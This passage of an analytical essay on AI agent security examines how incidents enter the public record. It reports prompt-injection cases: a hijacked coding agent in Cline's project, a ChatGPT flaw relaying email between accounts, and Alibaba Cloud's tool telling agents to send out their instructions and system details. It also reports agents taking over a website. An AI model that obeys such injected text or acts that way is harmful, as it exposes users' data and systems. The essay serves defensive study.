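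The attack builds on PromptPwnd, a weakness that researchers had already described (The Hacker News, 2026). It also fits the threat model of Gray Swan's competition.

The competition's success rates were less useful as a forecast. Agents that wrote code were the hardest of the three types to hijack in the competition, but in this incident a hijacked agent in a coding project made it possible to reach thousands of computers. The damage depended on the agent's excessive permissions and on how Cline handled its publishing credentials, neither of which a test of the model alone would have covered. Fixing the vulnerability on 9 February wasn't enough, because a stolen credential still worked eight days later.

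### Flaws outside the usual threat model

Some weaknesses in released products are in places that red teams seldom test. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* described a flaw that the security company Check Point had found in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept users' working environments separate, but all of them could reach the same internal service and leave text there. In a demonstration, the researchers got ChatGPT to pass email from one account to another through this service. OpenAI has since closed the route. A red team that attacked one account at a time would have missed the flaw, no matter how many messages it sent.

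Red teams also usually assume that the attacker is a stranger. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official tool was answering some ordinary requests with text that told AI agents to send their own instructions and details of the user's computer. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. A filter that trusted established suppliers would have let the text through.

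The evidence comes from one person's computer, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Nothing shows that any agent complied. But a user whose agent did comply might have had no reason to investigate, so the absence of reported victims is only weakly reassuring.

### What gets into the record

An incident enters the public record only if somebody detects it and then discloses it. For each kind of incident *k*,

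$$R_k = N_k \, d_k \, s_k$$

Here *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of incidents, *d<sub>k</sub>* the share that somebody detects, *s<sub>k</sub>* the share of detected incidents that become public, and *R<sub>k</sub>* the number on record. Suppose 100 agents delete files and 400 leak data. If people notice 80% of the deletions but only 5% of the leaks, and disclose half of what they notice, the record will contain 40 deletions and 10 leaks, even though leaks were four times as common.

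The Cline case shows how much detection can depend on how the attacker behaves. The credential theft left no public trace for three weeks, and an intruder who had used the credentials quietly might have gone unrecorded for much longer.

What the public learns about incidents depends on what companies choose to disclose. A Reuters story carried by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the story came out but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier disclosures by Anthropic and Google, each prompted by outside events, also suggest that disclosure depends on company choices.

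Researchers also supply much of the record. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The number of such reports depends on how many researchers are looking. Even the Cline attack may belong partly in this group, since *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the evidence as consistent with a research demonstration. Cline says no malicious code was delivered, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, labels the package malicious. A count of malicious attacks therefore depends on which description is used.

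Counts of published flaws have a similar bias. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The report's 2025 edition listed plausible threats, and the 2026 edition cites recorded flaws and breaches for nearly every category. These records are good evidence that the predicted weaknesses exist in real products.

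The report also counts security notices for each project, with 57 for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. These counts can't be used to rank the products by safety, because a project that investigates complaints and publishes its findings will collect more notices than one that leaves its email unanswered, as Cline did for five weeks.

OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. That count shows how many kinds of failure prompt injection can contribute to, but it doesn't measure the share of incidents prompt injection causes.

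Combining sources doesn't remove these biases. The public AI Incident Database's entry for the Cline attack draws on Khan's article, Cline's own account and reports from security companies. Using several sources makes the entry more reliable, but a database built from published accounts can't include an attack that nobody has written about.

Developers could estimate part of what is missing by testing how many attacks they detect. A company could plant 100 harmless attacks in the real traffic of its email assistant without telling the staff who monitor it. If the staff caught 20, the company could estimate *d* at 20% and multiply its count of detected attacks by five to estimate the total. That total would be too low if real attackers hid their work better than the testers did. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem for ordinary failures by grading a random sample of conversations instead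 of waiting for complaints, which they can do only because they have the logs.
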